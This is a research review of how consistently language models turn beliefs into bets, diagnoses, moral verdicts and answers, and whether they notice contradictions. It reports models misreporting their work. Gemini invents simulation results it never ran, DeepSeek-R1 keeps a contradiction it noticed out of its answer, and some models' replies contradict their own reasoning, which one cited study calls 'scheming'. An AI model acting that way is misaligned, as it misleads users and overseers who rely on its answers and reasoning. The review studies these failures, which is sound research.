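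Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions. A second number would probably have helped if the models had one belief for betting and another for stating probabilities, like Stalnaker's chess player, who has two sets of beliefs about good moves. The result is evidence against that kind of fragmentation, at least across these prompts, although the hidden number *z* can change with the reasoning a model happens to write.

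Smolin and Wilder plot the effective thresholds of three models. Those of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, were closest to the instructed thresholds and changed little with framing. Those of Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B were further off, and weaker models' thresholds shifted with framing. These models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. Suppose a model recommends screening patients when *z* is above 33 per cent but accepts the equivalent bet only when *z* is above 50 per cent. If *z* is 40 per cent, it will recommend screening and decline the bet, even though both answers rest on the same belief. The fault is in how the model turns that belief into a decision, so there are no conflicting beliefs to reconcile.

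### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of events on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and then asked them to bet on the same events with $100 to spend. The betting prompt gave the market's probability. If the market's probability is 45.4 per cent and the model's is 55.4 per cent, the model should bet on Yes. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, sets the stake at (0.554 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454), or 18.3 per cent of the money.

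Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at the wrong odds, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models also bet exactly the right amount.

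Neither team ran the other's test, so we can only infer why their conclusions differ by comparing the designs. The most likely reason is that Pal and colleagues' betting prompt changed the models' estimates. Smolin and Wilder's bets gave only the payoffs. Pal and colleagues' betting prompt showed the market's probability, which their first prompt had not, and told the model to form its own estimate before betting. A model could say 50 per cent when first asked, then estimate 40 per cent after seeing the market's 45.4 per cent, and bet on No. That bet would contradict its first estimate but match its second.

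Sensible learning from the market would not cause this reversal, because an estimate that moved part of the way from 50 per cent towards 45.4 per cent would still be above the market price. Chance does not fully explain it either, since each model mostly bet on the same side under two different instructions about what to maximise. The bets may reflect a fairly stable estimate that differs from the one the model gives without seeing a price. The inconsistency would then be between two estimates rather than between a belief and an action.

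The two studies also define success differently. Smolin and Wilder measure whether one number predicts a model's decisions, so a model whose betting threshold is always too high can still do well. Pal and colleagues compare every bet with the market price, so the same model would fail whenever its probability was slightly above the price. Pal and colleagues also tested models older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study showed framing effects too.

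Pal and colleagues also tested whether models revise their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. They obtained a model's probability of diabetes from part of a patient's record, then again after revealing the rest. The model also estimated how likely the new details would be with and without diabetes. These estimates and the first probability determine what the second should be. For example, if the first is 40 per cent and the details are twice as likely in a patient with diabetes, the odds go from 2:3 to 4:3 and the second should be 57 per cent. The typical gap between the required and actual probabilities was about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and about 50 for the least. But these probabilities came from the first token of the answer, the method that produced the larger inconsistencies for Li and colleagues.

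### What an action reveals

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to compare beliefs with actions, without assuming anything about the model's goals. A model's stated probability should reflect all the information the model has about the outcome. If it does, the model's action should tell us nothing more about the outcome once we know the stated probability.

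Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same 30 per cent probability of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. The model diagnoses heart disease in 100 of the patients and rules it out in the other 100. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information, each group should contain about 30 sick patients. If 45 of the sick patients are among those it diagnosed and 15 are in the other group, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

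Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks, using DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning levels. All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed, but the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 per cent for the others. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on *z*, which draws on all 16 answers, and found that their most capable models' decisions added little information about the outcome.

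A model can pass this test without having any meaningful belief. One that stated random probabilities and made random diagnoses would pass, because its actions would be unrelated to the patients' conditions. Yamin and colleagues add a second test, which checks that a model's choices shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as its stated probability of illness rises. Only one combination of model and task, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, clearly failed the second test. A model that skilfully misreports its beliefs could still pass both. The first test also requires the true outcomes, so unlike a Dutch book, it cannot be applied to an election until the result is known.

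Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities fit together, by checking whether its overall probability that a patient had a disease matched the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact. Models that did well on the tests of action did not necessarily do well on this one.

### Why a good score can mislead

More accurate models tend to be more consistent. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the link depends on the consistency check. On questions from forecasting sites, consistency on one check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy. On questions from news articles, the correlation for negation was −0.36, so models that did better on negation tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the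 overall link to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

They also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent directly. Their program asked it related questions and replaced its probabilities with the consistent set that a trader could use to make the largest guaranteed profit against it. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

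A model can be perfectly consistent while ignoring the question. One that answers 50 per cent to everything passes every paraphrase and negation test, but it fails when asked about three mutually exclusive outcomes, because its answers add up to 150 per cent. A model that is certain of one precise outcome, such as every share price rising by exactly 150 per cent, gives consistent probabilities for any set of events, even if those probabilities are wrong.

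The opposite mistake is to count a reasonable choice as an inconsistency. A model that gives a 40 per cent probability of disease and declines a 2:1 bet turns down an average gain of 0.2 points, but the bet loses 60 per cent of the time, so someone who dislikes risk could reasonably decline it. Smolin and Wilder accept that risk aversion could justify the higher thresholds that weaker models apply to bets. Pal and colleagues limit this problem by telling the models what to maximise, though a model may not follow the instruction. Yamin and colleagues' first test avoids it, because even if caution leads a model to decline more bets, its choices should add no information about the patient beyond the probability it states.

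## The same models compared with and without extended reasoning

Newer models tend to reason at greater length than older ones, but they also know more and make fewer mistakes. If a new model contradicts itself less often than an old one, the extra reasoning may not have contributed. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same model with more and with less reasoning. Many recent models have a setting that turns extended reasoning on and off, or at least up and down, without changing the weights.

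Turning reasoning on or off doesn't control exactly how much a model reasons. For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur turned on reasoning in five models and got an average of 33 tokens of it from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,639 from Qwen3.5-397B. Thirty-three tokens is only a sentence or two, so a model may show no change in such a test because it hardly reasoned. Some models also can't be compared with a version that does no reasoning, since the lowest setting on Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little.

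### Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule

Reasoning helps most clearly when the model can calculate the answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford used two games to test whether models update their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires.

The first is 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the model rates how well each candidate animal fits all the replies so far, and the researchers scale the ratings to add up to 1. Nobody knows the correct probabilities, because they depend on unknowns such as how likely an answerer is to reply Yes when asked whether a duck eats fish. Filbry and colleagues instead build the reference from the model's own judgments. In separate prompts, they ask it how likely each reply would be if the animal were an otter, a duck and so on,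 and then multiply the probabilities for each animal.

Suppose the replies to "Does it swim?" and "Does it eat fish?" are both Yes. The model gives each Yes a probability of 0.9 for an otter, but 0.9 and 0.3 respectively for a duck. The products are 0.81 and 0.27, so if there are no other candidates, the otter should get 75 per cent and the duck 25 per cent. If the model's overall ratings are 60 and 40 per cent instead, they conflict with the probabilities it gave for the separate questions. The game tests only self-consistency, so a model could pass even if it was certain that ducks live on fish.

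The second game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that does not depend on the model. Each world has eight invented classes of protein and six experiments that measure their invented attributes. The prompt gives the model a starting probability for each class, the world's full statistical rules and the results so far, and the model has to work out how probable each class now is. A program generates new names and random rules for every world, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training.

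One example has four equally likely classes and a reading of −1.466 on a made-up "Helix-Torsion Index". The index follows a normal distribution in each class, with a mean of −0.784 and a variance of 0.430 in a class called Xylocorein. Putting the reading into the formula for a normal distribution gives 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for a class called Nebulase, and almost nothing for the other two, so the probability of Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7 per cent. With reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, gave Xylocorein 64.3 per cent and Nebulase 35.7 per cent. With reasoning on, it worked through the formula for each class and got 96.7 per cent for Xylocorein.

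To score whole games, Filbry and colleagues measure how far the model's probabilities *p* are from the reference probabilities *q*:

divergence = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

This is zero when the two sets match and large when the model almost rules out something the reference allows.

Without reasoning, the beliefs of all five models in the main comparison drifted far from the reference within a few steps of either game. The models also chose their own questions and experiments, so poor beliefs led to poor choices. On average, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did.

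Three of the five models had a reasoning mode, and it helped all three in both games. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, where each experiment reveals an attribute exactly, their divergence stayed close to zero however many results they combined. Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal player. In 20 Questions, its ratings stayed mostly consistent with its separate judgments for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where a model ran out of tokens before finishing.

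Part of the improvement in 20 Questions may come from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. They used the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" with reasoning off, but asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers with reasoning on. In Li and colleagues' negation tests, token probabilities produced far more contradictions than written ones. The reference in 20 Questions also comes from the model, so it changes between the two modes. If reasoning leads a model to give nearly every reply a probability close to 0 or 1, the model has an easier set of judgments to combine. ProteinWorld provides stronger evidence because its reference is the same in both modes.

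Reasoning can also replace some of the external software that researchers have used to keep models consistent. A program called BED-LLM plays 20 Questions by asking a model only how likely a given reply is for a given animal, and does the rest of the arithmetic itself. The program helped older models, but when Filbry and colleagues had three reasoning models carry out the whole procedure in their reasoning, the models identified the animal about as often as they did with the program.

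In ProteinWorld, a model's context already contains all the information it needs. Like Schwarz's bad chess player, the model still has to work out what follows from that information. The game shows that a model can do this by reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model would recall a conflicting belief that isn't in the prompt.

### A calculation the model could not carry out

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the hidden attributes depend on one another and the experiments are noisy. To find how likely a result is for one class, the model would have to average over every possible combination of attributes, and no exact formula does this. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples and averages the results.

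Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. The table shows its answers to one example after two experiments. The last row gives the result of the divergence formula for each column, counting a probability of zero as one in a million, as the researchers do.

| Protein class | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
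|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly, recognised that the problem had no exact solution and chose Monte Carlo simulation, which it had no means of running. Its reasoning still described the sampling and gave invented results. Google releases only a summary of this model's reasoning, so the full text might have shown more hesitation.

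When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it reasoned about which classes could have produced the results. It treated each class's average attributes almost as if they were the only possible ones, and so ruled out two classes with a combined 42 per cent chance of being right. This is a serious mistake, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each class, and its answer was very close to the reference.

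Gemma 4 31B could not run code either, but it identified this limit and went straight to an approximation, so not all reasoning models invent simulation results. When a model does invent them, its reasoning makes a guess look like a calculated result. If a model used an invented result to decide between two conflicting beliefs, it would have no grounds for its choice.

### Moral verdicts

Moral dilemmas can't be solved by working through a formula. Madur gave five models 100 scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and took the majority verdict in each mode. The answer format put the verdict before the reasons, so with thinking off, the model gave its verdict before writing any argument.

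Ten of the cases had three versions that differed in a detail about a person, such as nationality, race, religion or age. Ten others had two versions with different wording but the same meaning. Each version went to the model in a separate request. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with thinking off to the result with thinking on.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Demographic sets with conflicting verdicts, out of 10 | Paraphrase pairs with conflicting verdicts, out of 10 | Scenarios where thinking changed the verdict |
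|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 3 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 9% |

Madur concludes that reasoning substantially reduces demographic inconsistency and recommends turning it on where fairness matters, but the numbers are too small to support much confidence. Across the five models, conflicting demographic sets fell from nine to five out of 50. If exactly four sets changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. Conflicting paraphrase pairs rose from two to four out of 50. Across both tests, the models contradicted themselves 11 times without reasoning and nine times with it.

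Some of the demographic differences may not be inconsistencies. The details that varied included age, occupation and criminal record, and a thoughtful person might think one of these matters in some cases. Reasoning that made a model ignore a relevant detail would improve its score on this test.

Extended reasoning changed the ethical framework named in a model's answers more often than it changed the verdict. The framework label, such as utilitarian (based on consequences) or deontological (based on duties), differed between modes in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios, compared with 1 to 9 per cent for the verdict. Labels had more room to vary, since there were six of them and only two verdicts. They also varied more when a model answered the same scenario repeatedly in a single mode, differing in 4 to 22 per cent of scenarios, compared with up to 7 per cent for verdicts. Ordinary variation could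 therefore account for much of the difference between modes, so these results are not strong evidence that extended reasoning led the models to justify the same verdicts in new ways.

Madur also reports that thinking brought the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But he picked these scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so agreement would tend to rise on a second run by chance alone. On the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed, agreement could only fall, and in four of them one model gave a different answer. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement between the models was almost the same with and without thinking.

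### Stated probabilities and diagnoses

Medical diagnosis lies between these cases. Bayes' rule applies, but nobody gives the model the probabilities it would need. Yamin and colleagues compared GPT-5's stated probabilities with its diagnoses on the same four tasks at its minimal and high reasoning settings. They also asked for each probability with a second prompt, in which they told the model that they would score its answer by squared error. A model gets the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability it considers right, so the second prompt should not change the model's answers.

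Each arrow in the table runs from minimal to high reasoning. The first two columns of numbers are in percentage points. The last column shows how much the error falls when the model's action is added to its stated probability. Ideally, the reduction is zero.

| Task | Shift between the two prompts | Variation when repeating one prompt | Error reduction from adding the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.2 → 4.6 | 7.9 → 5.9 | 18.4% → 9.9% |
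| Infant crying | 14.5 → 8.1 | 17.0 → 9.7 | 6.3% → 6.9% |
| Childhood fever | 12.4 → 6.8 | 14.7 → 10.0 | −0.1% → 1.9% |
| Diabetes | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 10.0 | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Average | 10.8 → 7.0 | 11.0 → 8.9 | 6.2% → 4.9% |

More reasoning brought the answers to the two prompts closer together in three of the four tasks. But except for diabetes at minimal reasoning, the gap between prompts was not much larger than the variation when GPT-5 answered one prompt repeatedly. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from less random variation, and the framing may have had little effect to begin with. On diabetes, high reasoning more than doubled the random variation.

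The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning brought GPT-5's probabilities into line with its diagnoses. The average error reduction fell only because of heart disease, and these figures have wide uncertainty. A second statistic, which measures how strongly the action and the illness are related once the stated probability is known, fell in three tasks and rose for diabetes. High reasoning was not consistently better or worse than the other setting in Yamin and colleagues' weighted-average test of whether the probabilities fit together.

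### Emotional appeals against a fixed rule

In some tasks, reasoning cannot improve a model's consistency because the model is already consistent without it. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models cases to decide by strict rules. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require at least 680, so the right decision is to refuse. One version of the case adds a vivid story of hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length.

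The emotional stories made almost no difference to approval rates, which were 0.1 percentage points lower than with a neutral passage (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.4 points higher). The models did respond to relevant facts. When the researchers changed a decisive one, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the new correct decision 82 per cent of the time. The three models tested with unusual thresholds, such as a minimum score of 723, still decided correctly and ignored the stories, so they did not depend on having memorised common thresholds. People find it harder to ignore irrelevant information. In 48 studies of jurors that Chun and Elkins cite, inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after jurors were told to disregard it.

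They then ran two separate reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, rather than turning on reasoning in the first eight. The shift was −1.4 points, but with only 581 responses the interval ran from −9.3 to +6.5, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the emotional story in every case and dismissed it as irrelevant before applying the rules. This reasoning looks like it would prevent a framing effect, but models that answered without it showed hardly any.

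The evidence is less clear when a rule requires interpretation. In an ambiguous grade appeal, the model had to decide whether a student's draft showed "substantial progress". An emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. This was the largest shift among the ambiguous cases, but the researchers treat it as a reason for another experiment rather than as a finding, which seems right.

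### Recognising a textbook experiment

Classic tests of human bias pose another problem because models' training data includes descriptions of them. In the best-known test of framing, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Other participants got the same options described by the number of deaths. According to Chun and Elkins, 72 per cent chose the certain option when it was described by lives saved, and 22 per cent when it was described by deaths. A model that reasons about this problem might work out that the two versions are equivalent or simply recognise the experiment.

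*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tried to separate these possibilities by testing GPT-OSS-120B on the textbook problem and a version with an invented story. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented it as a routine task. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model chose the certain option only 2 percentage points more often under the positive wording, with either story. When the prompt did name it, the gap was 62 points for the textbook story and 79 for the invented one. In those cases, the model seems to have produced the result that such experiments are famous for.

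The larger effect on the invented story shows that the model was not just repeating the published percentages. It may have learned the general pattern that framing experiments produce, or it may have taken the name as an instruction. Bose used only one story of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 may also come from the particular stories.

A more striking case is his test of conformity, in which five scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before GPT-OSS-120B answered. The model never went along with them in the unnamed version, but it did so 83 per cent of the time when the prompt said that this was a replication of Solomon Asch's experiment. In some of these responses, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. By this report's working definition of belief, it is doubtful that the model's belief about the line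 changed along with its answer.

Anchoring is the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Bose scored it on a scale where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the number did. Human studies give about 0.49. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But a model asked for the price of a commodity that does not exist has no other information, so using the number may be reasonable, as Bose points out. If different anchors lead to different estimates, the model is responding to different evidence and has no earlier belief to reconcile.

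Bose did not vary how much the model reasoned, but his results affect how to interpret any experiment that does. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognize a famous test. It could then give the answer it had read was rational, which would lower the measured bias, or the answer typical of human participants, which would raise it, without any change in how it handles ordinary decisions. A useful comparison would need new scenarios, no mention of the experiment, and a bias large enough without reasoning for an improvement to show. In the version of Bose's framing test that did not name the experiment, the bias was only 2 points, which leaves little room for improvement.

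### Calculation and judgment

Extended reasoning makes answers more consistent when it lets a model finish a calculation that it would otherwise guess at. Having a correct rule is not enough, because both versions of ProteinWorld have one, but Gemini needed code to apply it in the hard version.

A moral dilemma or an uncertain diagnosis leaves a model more to decide, including which considerations to raise and how much weight to give them. Two sensible chains of thought can therefore lead to different probabilities, as they did in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. More reasoning may make the probabilities vary less, as it did for GPT-5 on heart disease, or more, as it did on diabetes.

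In ProteinWorld, the models became more consistent because they got more answers right. Nobody had given them an earlier answer that conflicted with the new one, so even these large gains do not show reconciliation in the full sense. Testing whether the models would notice such a conflict requires an experiment in which the contradiction is already in the context.

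## Whether models notice a contradiction placed in front of them

When both conflicting claims are in the prompt, a model only has to notice the conflict, not recall the claims. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models logic puzzles containing such conflicts.

### Contradictions planted in a chain of rules

Each puzzle has a chain of five rules: if A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F. The prompt also says that A is true and C is false, and includes at least one irrelevant rule. It then asks whether F is True, False or Indeterminate, and the researchers count only Indeterminate as correct. They used random strings instead of letters. To find the conflict, a model has to work out that the rules make C true, so it can't just match the statement about C against the question.

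When the puzzles contained no contradiction, 14 of the 16 models got at least 95 per cent of them right, even with chains of 128 rules. When there was a contradiction, the seven instruction-tuned models, which usually give short direct answers, gave one correct answer in 840 attempts. The nine reasoning-tuned models did better, scoring between 7.5 and 72.5 per cent.

The table shows the share of puzzles that six reasoning models got right, with 20 puzzles for each position of the contradiction. The position made a large difference for some of the models.

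| Model | Contradiction before the rules | Contradiction after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% |

The first four did much better when the contradiction came last, close to the question. For each of the other two, the 5-point gap is a difference of one puzzle, and two larger reasoning models did better when the contradiction came first. No position is best for every model, but changing the order can determine whether a model responds to a contradiction, even though the order makes no logical difference.

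Islam and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned models complete the chain instead of checking the premises. These models mostly answered True, which the rules imply if one ignores the statement about C. But a bias towards True would produce the same results, since True was the right answer to every puzzle without a contradiction. The instruction-tuned models also had at most 128 tokens for their answers, which left little room for checking. However, a version of Gemma 4 12B with 6,144 tokens for reasoning still got only three of 40 puzzles right, compared with none for one version with the short limit.

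A model might also notice the contradiction and still answer True. The prompt included no instructions for conflicting premises, and in classical logic F still follows from them. The researchers removed the reasoning before scoring the answers, so they could not tell how often this happened. The low scores show that these models rarely acted on the contradiction, but they do not show that the models missed it.

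### Stronger models

None of the 16 models has more than 27 billion weights, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the best current models would fail. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested some stronger models on contradictory descriptions of where objects lie on a map, and explicitly gave them the option of pointing out the inconsistency. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, pointed it out in 99 per cent of 380 cases, while GPT-4o did so in 15 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 58 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which does not produce extended reasoning. Reasoning models therefore keep their advantage among stronger systems, though the explicit option to report the conflict may account for some of o4-mini's near-perfect score.

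Recent models still differ on harder problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on 30 engineering problems, each made impossible by a flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 28 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, although Opus 4.8 solved slightly more of the sound problems. A second round of testing did not reproduce the gap between Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, so the figure of 7 may not be stable. Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, stated the flaw and, with one exception, answered a repaired version of the problem, so a reader can at least see what they changed.

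### Solving a problem and checking it

The most direct comparison of prompted and unprompted detection uses US tax cases. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) asked six models to calculate a person's tax, or to return no answer if the facts did not settle it. They then inserted contradictions into the cases. In one, Alice earned $39,212 and she and her husband Bob filed separately, but an added sentence said they filed jointly. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the right answer to the original case. When asked separately, and only, whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same model pointed out that the case described the couple as filing both jointly and separately.

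The table gives averages over three runs. There were 108 contradictory cases and 91 original ones.

| Model | Gave no answer to a contradictory case | Flagged the contradiction when asked to check | Wrongly flagged an original case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 15% | 75% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 69% | 0% |
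| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 77% | 4% |

The first four models reason before answering by default, and the last two answered directly. The first four were far more accurate on the original cases, perhaps because they reasoned, but reasoning did not lead them to stop at contradictions. Sonnet's 43 per cent probably reflects general uncertainty, since it also declined to answer 16.5 per cent of the original cases.

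When the researchers instead deleted a necessary fact, such as Alice's income, the four reasoning models declined to answer in 27 to 92 per cent of cases. A model can't complete the calculation without the missing number, but when a problem gives two contradictory values, it can continue with either one. Some of the models may have noticed the contradiction and picked a value anyway. The researchers couldn't tell, because the answer format had no room for comments and they did not see the reasoning.

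Detection also depended on the kind of contradiction. When asked to check, the four reasoning models caught 95 to 97 per cent of conflicts over filing status but only 30 to 59 per cent of those over dependants. Some of the conflicts over dependants are not strict contradictions, because a taxpayer can have a child who does not legally count as a dependant.

Tests on mathematics problems show how far reasoning narrows the difference. Li, Li and colleagues (2025, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*) wrote 1,200 problems with contradictory premises or faulty partial solutions. They gave each problem to 15 models, with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with thinking both off and on. Each arrow in the table points from the result with thinking off to the result with thinking on.

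| Model | Reported the error without the instruction | Reported the error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% → 27% | 60% → 57% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% → 32% | 62% → 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

Without the instruction, thinking raised detection by 6 to 11 percentage points. The instruction raised detection by 28 to 45 points, and thinking added nothing once the models had it. The instruction had an even larger effect on o4-mini, which reported 4 per cent of the errors without it and 74 per cent with it.

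A similar gap appears when instructions conflict. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, told five small and mid-sized models to adopt two opposing roles at once, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged some conflict in 96 per cent of replies, but they did so in only half of their replies to ordinary tasks.

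### Both claims on the page

In one transcript, o4-mini writes down both conflicting claims and carries on. The problem, from the tests by Li and colleagues, describes a campus that starts the year with 10 students and doubles its numbers at the end of every month. It also gives the population at the end of May as 10 multiplied by 2³, then asks how many students have joined by then.

The published reasoning counts the doublings month by month and reaches five by the end of May, which would give 10 × 2⁵ = 320 students, or 310 new ones. The next step instead uses the other claim, that the multiplier is 2³, with the comment that there may be "a slight mix-up" between the five months and what is asked. The final answer gives three doublings by the end of May, for a total of 80 students, 70 of them new.

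The researchers take the remark as evidence that the model had identified the inconsistency. That seems generous, because the reasoning mentions that the two numbers differ but never that one of the claims must be false, and the answer presents three doublings as a fact about a campus where five doublings had just taken place. But OpenAI releases only summaries of o4-mini's reasoning, so the full version may have been clearer.

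DeepSeek-R1 noticed a contradiction in a problem about knitting but didn't tell the user. The problem says that a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, and it gives the amount Mariah has used as both a quarter of a skein and 182 yards, which is half a skein. In its reasoning, the model returned to this several times and called it a contradiction. It then guessed that the quarter was a distraction and used the 182 yards. Its final answer gave a total without mentioning that the problem was faulty, so only someone who read the reasoning would know.

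The same gap between reasoning and answer appears when a prompt contradicts a model's prior knowledge. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that only about a third of responses flagged such a conflict, and that models sometimes noticed one in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. Gemini and Qwen models sometimes flagged the conflict and then adopted the prompt's claim anyway. The rate of reported conflicts can therefore understate how many the models noticed.

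### Contradictions in a model's own output

A chain of thought can also contradict the answer that follows it. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICBench, which covers three kinds of inconsistency in reasoning models, including this one. Another is giving different answers when the setting changes, for example from an open question to multiple choice. The third is changing an answer because of a misleading hint, such as a remark that a top student chose A.

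For these two kinds, the score corrects for how often a model disagrees with itself when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. If 20 per cent of repeated answers disagree and 40 per cent disagree across settings, the score is (0.4 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25. The table gives scores for five sizes of Qwen3. The first two columns of scores use problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the last column compares stated opinions with choices of action.

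| Model | Change of setting | Misleading hint | Words against actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Larger models were more consistent in mathematics, but size made little difference to how well their actions matched their opinions. These scores compare separate conversations, so the conflicting answers never appear together in the model's context. They do when the model's reasoning ends with one answer and its reply gives another. Among responses that ICBench had already found inconsistent in one of the first two ways, the reply contradicted the reasoning more than 30 per cent of the time for Qwen3-0.6B and the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model. Yang and colleagues call such behaviour "scheming", but in models this small a mistake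 is a more likely explanation.

Shortening the reasoning made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B less consistent on all three kinds of test. When the researchers made the models skip their reasoning, the effect of misleading hints nearly doubled. The researchers also told the models to stay within their usual average number of tokens and set a hard limit at that length. This would have cut off any longer response, so unfinished answers may explain part of the increase in inconsistency.

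Mismatches also occur in larger models. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, had Claude Opus 4.6 read transcripts from safety tests and flag those where the reasoning did not support the answer. The share flagged ranged from 0 to 26 per cent across three models and several tests, and was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of its development a text came from. In one case, Gemini's reasoning ended by favouring evaluation, but it answered pretraining, the first stage of training.

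Such reversals were a minority of the flagged transcripts. In most, the reasoning was missing or too thin to support the answer. Gemini's reasoning was available only as a summary, which could make it look thinner than it was. The method is also poor at finding direct contradictions. In a trial on 60 labelled transcripts, Opus correctly labelled none of the five whose reasoning argued for incompatible conclusions, even though its instructions described that category. Santano suggests that the examples may have been too subtle.

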